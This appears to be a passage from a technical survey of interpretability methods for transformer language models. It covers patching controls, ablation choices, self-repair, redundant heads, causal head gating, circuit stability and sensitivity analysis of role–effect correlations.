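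If an attention head determines whether the model adds or subtracts, moving its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. When Quirke did this, the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209 nats. In a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, the patch raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.338 nats, so the change of operation was not responsible for the increase. Other candidate answers also became more likely, including ones that made no sense, which suggests that the patch carried over general features of the source prompt.

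Quirke used several such controls:

| Control patch | What it keeps the same | What a similar effect would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Same computation | The operation requested | The patch carries general context. |
| Same answer | The answer, but not the operation | The patch carries the answer or general context. |
| Same prompt | Everything | Patching itself disturbs the model. |
| Random | The size of the change | Any change of that size would do. |

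Given this result, the rise of 1.209 does not show that this head's output carries "addition". The ablation and its repair are still evidence that the head matters for questions about time. The measured control effect is 0.129 larger than the effect of changing the operation, but Quirke reports no confidence intervals for these patches, and the difference could easily be noise.

The result also isn't evidence that the model lacks a movable representation of the operation, which could be in the feed-forward layers, in the residual stream, or spread across several heads. The method might also be unable to detect it, so a negative result needs a positive control, a case where the method should work. Quirke added a known task vector to prompts that did not specify a task, and the success rate rose from 27% to 80%. But when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, the same vector never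 changed the answer. In a tiny model trained on addition and subtraction, a similar intervention could override the prompt, with a success rate of 94% compared with 33% for the best random control. This worked for only one of three training runs; the other two did not form a suitable representation to test.

The main experiment moved one head's output in a large model against the prompt's instructions, and none of these positive controls did the same. Its negative results therefore don't establish whether such a representation exists. They also cover only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type.

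Dahiya and Blondin give another example of how much a random control can change an interpretation. They replaced the residual stream at the second mention of the repeated name with its value from a prompt that had a different name there. In the early Pythia-160M, this raised the logit difference by 0.953. Replacing it with random numbers scaled to the same overall size raised the logit difference by 0.920. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from destroying the original value rather than from the new name.

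### Does the direction matter?

Some claims are about one direction within a head's output. Basavaraj and Kumar tested a proposal that models work better if each head's output at a position excludes the component along the head's own value vector at that position. A benefit could have another cause, since removing any direction might help, as might the extra adjustable parameters.

The experiment compared three versions of a 51-million-parameter model, each trained from scratch. One was unmodified, one removed the part along the value vector, and one removed the part along an arbitrary direction fixed at the start. Both modified versions learned how much to remove. Eight random seeds gave 24 training runs in all. Within each seed, all three versions started with the same weights and trained on the same text in the same order, so the comparison could use eight paired differences.

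| Comparison | Mean difference in loss (nats) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary direction minus unmodified | +0.0011 | 0.197 |
| Value direction minus unmodified | −0.0029 | 0.0023 |
| Value direction minus arbitrary direction | −0.0040 | 0.0018 |

Lower loss is better. The last row matters most for the claim about direction. A significant result for one version and a non-significant result for the other would not have shown that the versions differ, because their true effects could be similar. The seed is the right unit of analysis because the eight seeds are separate training runs and the claim is about training.

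The benefit is tiny, equivalent to raising the probability of each correct token by about 0.3%. The arbitrary direction is also an imperfect control because it stays fixed, while the value direction changes with every token. The benefit might therefore come from removing something different at each position. The comparison is also uneven because the models learned to remove part of the value direction in every layer but to add to the arbitrary direction in the later layers. Basavaraj and Kumar suggest using an earlier token's value vector as a control, since it would also change from token to token.

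The paper reports running eight of the twelve planned seeds per version and dropping two other versions and a test on a larger model. The result applies to models trained with the modification from the start, so it does not show that removing the same direction from a finished model is harmless.

### When the output changes but the outcome doesn't

An ablation that has no effect on the outcome of interest may simply have failed to change the model. Kendiukhov's study of Geneformer ruled this out. The heads whose attention best matched known regulatory links changed the logits 23 times as much as random heads did, yet the quality of the predictions (AUROC) barely moved. (The 23-fold figure comes from making the attention of ten heads uniform, not from zeroing them.)

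Kendiukhov concludes that the supposedly regulatory heads are less important than random ones because zeroing 20 random heads slightly lowered AUROC. The p-value for that drop is below 10⁻⁸, but the test used results for 280 suppressed genes and only one set of 20 heads, so it is strong evidence only about those heads. Zeroing a different random set of 50 heads lowered AUROC by only 0.0002. A fair comparison would use many random sets, as Huang's does.

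Where the outcome was measured may be a more serious problem. The AUROC evaluates scores from the model's attention weights, not its final output, and its starting value of 0.704 matches the one Kendiukhov reports for attention in layer 13. If the ablation tests also used layer 13, zeroing a component after that layer's attention could not change the AUROC, however important that component was to the model.

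The other ablations fit this explanation. Zeroing every head in layer 14 or the feed-forward parts of layers 13 to 15 left AUROC exactly the same, but zeroing the feed-forward part of layer 8 changed it. The regulatory signal was strongest in the later layers, so many of the top-ranked heads were probably too late to affect the measurement, while random sets would include more early heads. That would also explain how the top-ranked heads could change the logits so much and AUROC so little. Drawing the control heads from the same layers as the top-ranked heads, and measuring the outcome from the model's final output, would show whether the regulatory heads are unimportant.

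## How much does a head's measured effect depend on the method?

A head's measured effect depends on both the head and what replaces its output. Analyses that link roles to effects usually treat the effect as a property of the head alone.

The correlation between heads' effects and their roles would stay the same if a change of method multiplied every effect by the same factor, but it could change if the new method altered which heads have the larger effects.

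### Four replacements for a head's output

Suppose a head writes a single number, which is 2, 3, 3, 4 and 13 on five prompts. For every unit by which the replacement differs from the number the head would normally have written, the model's loss rises by 0.1 nats. (This is an invented example, and real heads write long vectors.)

| Ablation | Replacement | What it asks | Average effect (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
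| Zero | 0 | What if the head wrote nothing? | 0.50 |
| Mean | 5 | What if it wrote its average on every prompt? | 0.32 |
| Resample | One of the five values at random | What if it wrote its output for a random prompt? | 0.37 |
| Optimal | 3 | What if it wrote the constant that does least damage? | 0.24 |

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* introduced the last method, which finds the constant by gradient descent. None of the four replacements carries information about the current prompt, so the paper attributes any damage beyond the 0.24 nats under optimal ablation to "spoofing", in which the replacement gives later layers misleading input. In the example, spoofing accounts for 0.26 of the 0.50 nats under zero ablation.

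Spoofing is likely when a replacement creates activations that did not occur in training. Zero is outside this head's normal range of 2 to 13. The mean of 5 is inside the range, but no prompt produces it. A resampled value is always a normal output for the head, but it may conflict with what other heads computed from the actual prompt. An optimal constant can also be abnormal, although no other constant does less damage.

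The paper compared these methods on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, using both heads and feed-forward blocks. It also patched in outputs from paired prompts with different names.

| Ablation | Optimal effect as a share of this effect (median component) | Rank correlation with paired-prompt patching |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
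| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation therefore had about nine times the effect of optimal ablation. The rank correlations matter more here because they limit how far a role–effect correlation can move. If role correlates at r with one measure of effect, and that measure correlates at ρ with another, then the correlation between role and the second measure must lie within

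rρ ± √[(1 − r²)(1 − ρ²)].

Suppose heads' roles and effects correlate at 0.50 when the effects are measured by paired-prompt patching. That correlation could then be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.82 under optimal ablation, and anywhere from −0.40 to 0.99 under zero ablation. These ranges are only outer limits, but they show that two methods with a rank correlation of 0.590 could lead to opposite conclusions.

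Optimal ablation needs a separate fit for each head. Because the fit uses a sample of prompts, researchers should measure the effect on held-out prompts. The paper measures how far predictions move from those of the intact model instead of from the right answer, so a harmful head gets a positive effect, just as a helpful one does.

### Corrupted prompts and output measures

Patching results depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* patched each head of GPT-2 small on 500 John and Mary prompts. It corrupted the second mention of the repeated name in two ways, by swapping in the other name and by adding large random noise to the token's initial vector. It counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

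When the study measured effects in probability, the name swap detected one of the three heads that earlier work had found to copy the right name, but neither of the two heads that respond to a repeated name. Noise detected one of the repeated-name heads and none of the copying heads.

Noise even gave the wrong sign for the effect of head 10 in layer 0, which appeared to harm performance. Earlier work had found that this head helps by signalling that a name has occurred twice. The head normally attends from the second mention of the name to the first, but noise largely removed this attention, so the negative effect probably came from the abnormal input.

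The choice of output measure also affected which heads were detected. With name swaps, logit difference detected both heads known to push against the right name, but probability detected only one. This is probably because the right name already has a low probability on a corrupted prompt, so a harmful head can't lower it much further. The study recommends swapping names and using logit difference.

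### Self-repair

Even with a good replacement, a head that contributes a lot can have a small ablation effect, because later components partly make up for the change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this self-repair as the head's direct effect (the amount its own output adds to the logit of the right token) minus the fall in that logit when they ablated the head. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the logit falls by 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

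Self-repair has been found in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models on ordinary text, mostly for heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

Self-repair has several causes. Another head may take over the ablated head's function, or later neurons may normally cancel part of what the head writes. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and those neurons respond by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

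A third cause is normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head tends to shorten the stream, which gives a smaller scale S′ and enlarges everything that remains. If nothing else responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 15, the direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component has compensated for the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair, but they consider this figure very rough.

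Zero ablation is especially likely to have this side effect. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, zero ablation reduced the scale 100% of the time, mean ablation 99%, and resample ablation 91%. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the scale fixed.

Self-repair can change the role–effect correlation only if it removes a larger share of some heads' effects than of others'. Suppose one head has a direct effect of 1.0, of which later components restore 90%, and another has a direct effect of 0.2 and no repair. Their ablation effects are 0.1 and 0.2, so their order reverses. Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair will seldom change which heads count as important, because a few heads have much larger effects than the rest. Their argument is less reassuring for a correlation, especially a rank correlation, because it uses every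 head.

The ablation effect measures what the model loses without the head, and the direct effect measures what the head itself adds to the answer in normal operation, so neither is the head's single true effect.

### When either of two heads is enough

Suppose heads A and B both copy the right name to the output, and the model needs only one of them.

| Heads removed | Log-probability of the right answer | Effect (nats) |
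|---|---|---|
| None | −0.2 | |
| A | −0.2 | 0 |
| B | −0.2 | 0 |
| A and B | −2.2 | 2.0 |

Removing heads A and B one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Denoising would suggest that each does, because when both heads are corrupted, restoring either one alone raises the log-probability by 2.0.

This redundancy can reverse the correlation between role and effect. Suppose A and B each have a role score of 0.9, and a third head, C, has a role score of 0.1, an effect of 0.3 and no backup. Ablating one head at a time gives A and B effects of 0, so the correlation is −1. Averaging A's effect with B present (0) and with B absent (2.0) gives 1.0, and the same calculation gives 1.0 for B, so the correlation becomes 1. For two heads, this average is the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit among contributors.

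Ablating several heads together reveals redundancy between them, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of heads ablated. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and about 481 million sets of five. Testing every pair on 100 prompts takes more than a million runs. Removing more heads also takes the model further from its normal activations.

Removing all the heads with high role scores together, with matched controls for comparison, takes less compute but gives no separate effect for each head.

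### Causal head gating

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) estimate a score for every head without testing each combination of heads. They multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, keep the model's weights fixed, and use gradient descent to find the gate values that make the model best at predicting the right text for a task. Starting from these values, they fit the gates twice more, once with a slight pressure towards 1 and once towards 0.

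A head is "facilitating" if its gate stays near 1 even under pressure to close, "interfering" if its gate stays near 0 even under pressure to open, and "irrelevant" if its gate follows the pressure. In the two-head example, pressure to close should shut only one of A and B, and small differences between runs could determine which. The same head could therefore look facilitating in one run and irrelevant in another.

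Nam and colleagues fitted gates for three task types in four Llama 3 models, with ten random seeds each. The table gives the range across models of the share of heads with a facilitation score of at least 0.5.

| Task | Facilitating in all ten runs | Facilitating in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% |

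They conclude that the models contain several sets of heads, each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. Some of the variation may also be noise from the fitting. The share in the last column can only grow with more runs.

A fit takes minutes even for a large model, but researchers need several fits, and the gates do not show what a head computes. Each fit also gives only one score per head for the whole task, so it does not measure effects on individual prompts. Within a fit, one head's gate may be open because another's is closed, so the scores are not independent across heads. Averaging the gates over many fits before correlating them with role scores should reduce this dependence.

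### How much do circuits vary with the data?

Many studies look for a circuit, a small part of the model that can perform a task, rather than for single heads. They often define the circuit by its edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another's input. Méloux and colleagues measured the effects of edges, so their figures do not apply directly to heads.

Patching each edge on each prompt in GPT-2 small gave the exact effects. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. For such an edge, averaging over 100 independent prompts would give a standard error of about 5% of the mean.

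Exact patching is too slow for most models, so researchers often approximate it with attribution patching. With the simplest version of attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. More prompts would reduce this noise but would not correct any systematic error in the approximation.

Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of 100 edges each with that overlap would share about 72 edges.

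Part of this instability may come from the cut-off for including an edge. An edge just above the cut-off in one sample can fall just below it in the next, even if its estimated effect barely changes. A correlation between role scores and effects has no such cut-off, so an overlap of 0.561 does not mean the correlation would be equally unstable.

Changing the analysis had larger effects. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one circuit for the John and Mary task had an overlap of only 0.071 with the most typical circuit. But the circuits in this comparison had between 3 and 12 edges and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Because they described the model poorly, the low overlap between them is weak evidence about whether good circuits would agree.

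Méloux and colleagues do not claim that their results rule out a stable mechanism. We would expect unstable circuits if several circuits explained the behaviour equally well, but small samples and approximation errors can also produce them.

### Different circuits, same mechanism?

Two other studies disagree about what such variation means. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) argues that different circuits can carry out the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) argues that the circuits it examines are not interchangeable.

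| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Task | Copying random words | John and Mary |
| What varied | Word frequency and the sample of prompts | Seven choices in the analysis |
| Typical overlap of edges | 0.37 to 0.79, depending on the model | 0.04 |
| How often two circuits were both right or both wrong | 78–93% in the four larger models | 60% |

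Bayat Makou and colleagues used the same method to extract 75 circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, even circuits from words of similar frequency had an average overlap of only 0.385. Yet a circuit from one sample performed almost exactly as well on another sample of similar words, with an accuracy ratio between 0.990 and 1.017 across models.

In their study of Pythia-1.4B, only about 27% of a circuit's edges appeared under all five word-frequency conditions, but all 25 heads with the characteristic attention pattern of induction belonged to this shared part. The heads with a given role can therefore be stable even if the connections between components vary.

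The evidence for a single mechanism is incomplete. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether edges found with only one range of word frequencies helped more with those words than with others. The edges helped with other words 81% to 97% as much as with their own under resample ablation, and 66% to 96% as much under mean ablation. The advantage for their own words was not statistically significant under mean ablation, but it was larger than under resample ablation in the three largest models, so the study does not rule out such an advantage. Zero ablation did not resolve the question because it left those three models with almost no correct answers.

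Mahale varied the method, including the ablation, the corrupted prompts, the output measure and the rule for circuit size. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. He turned each circuit into a short statement of where in the model the behaviour occurs and how many components it involves, as a company might do for the documentation that EU law requires. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. When he left size out of the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the statements still differed 27% of the time. Statements from random circuits of the same sizes differed 38% of the time, so the real circuits did contain some consistent information.

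To test whether the circuits did the same thing, Mahale checked whether they got the same prompts right. They agreed 60% of the time, about what chance would produce given their accuracies. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. He concludes that the circuits are not different descriptions of one mechanism.

That conclusion seems too strong. A third of the circuits had only ten edges, and the least accurate size group was right 51% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing between two names. Circuits this inaccurate would have a kappa near zero whatever mechanism the full model used. Kappa was also low for large, accurate circuits, but those make few errors, and different ablations could cause different errors even if the mechanism were the same.

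The 78% to 93% agreement in the Pythia models has the same weakness, because two circuits that are each right on 90% of prompts would agree on 82% by chance. The better evidence from Bayat Makou and colleagues is that their circuits kept working on new samples.

According to both studies, a single circuit should not count as the unique explanation of a behaviour. Their disagreement may be largely due to what they varied. Changing the data while keeping one reasonably accurate method mostly produced circuits that could replace each other, whereas changing the method produced circuits that differed in size, accuracy and the question they answered. Neither study tested whether a correlation between head roles and effects holds under such changes.

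### Reporting every reasonable analysis

A sensitivity analysis tests how much the findings depend on the method. The researcher lists the defensible interventions, output measures and prompt sets, recomputes the role–effect correlation for every combination, and reports all the results. The table below gives invented correlations for 144 heads.

| Ablation | Logit difference, prompt set 1 | Logit difference, prompt set 2 | Log-probability, prompt set 1 | Log-probability, prompt set 2 |
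|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Mean | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Resample | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Optimal | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The correlations range from −0.07 to 0.38, with a median of about 0.24. A paper that reported only one analysis could have given any of these values. The choice of method matters most. Zero ablation gives an average correlation of 0.03, compared with 0.28 for the other three methods. Among those three, switching from logit difference to log-probability lowers the average by 0.11, and switching prompt sets lowers it by 0.05.

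The researcher should decide which analyses are defensible before seeing the results. Zero ablation can produce abnormal activations, which is a good reason to exclude it, but excluding it only after it gives a correlation near zero would be cherry-picking. If the researcher keeps it, the conclusion is that role predicts the effect of replacing a head's output with a typical value, but not the effect of removing the output.

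The report should also include combinations that fail. More than half of Mahale's combinations produced no circuit, and the failure rate ranged from 0.3% for one output measure to 78% for another, so the remaining results came disproportionately from one measure. Standardising the output measure would have lowered his rate of conflicting statements only from 73.2% to 59.4%, and standardising the ablation only to 70.1%, so agreeing on one setting would not have solved the problem.

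The 16 correlations are not independent tests, because they use the same heads and role scores. Mahale calculates no p-values across his combinations. A permutation test can still give one p-value for the whole table. For each permutation, the researcher shuffles the role scores among heads within each layer, recomputes all 16 correlations with those shuffled scores, and compares their median with the median of the actual correlations.

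Some of the spread between methods will be sampling noise. If one method's correlations differ by 0.05 between random halves of the prompts, a 0.05 gap between two methods is no evidence that the methods disagree.

The extra work is modest. Both output measures come from the same runs, so with 200 prompts in each set, the table needs 230,400 ablated runs plus the fitting for optimal ablation. Every row removes one head at a time, so self-repair could distort all 16 correlations in the same direction. Adding a row for gates averaged over several fits would test whether the result depends on treating heads separately.
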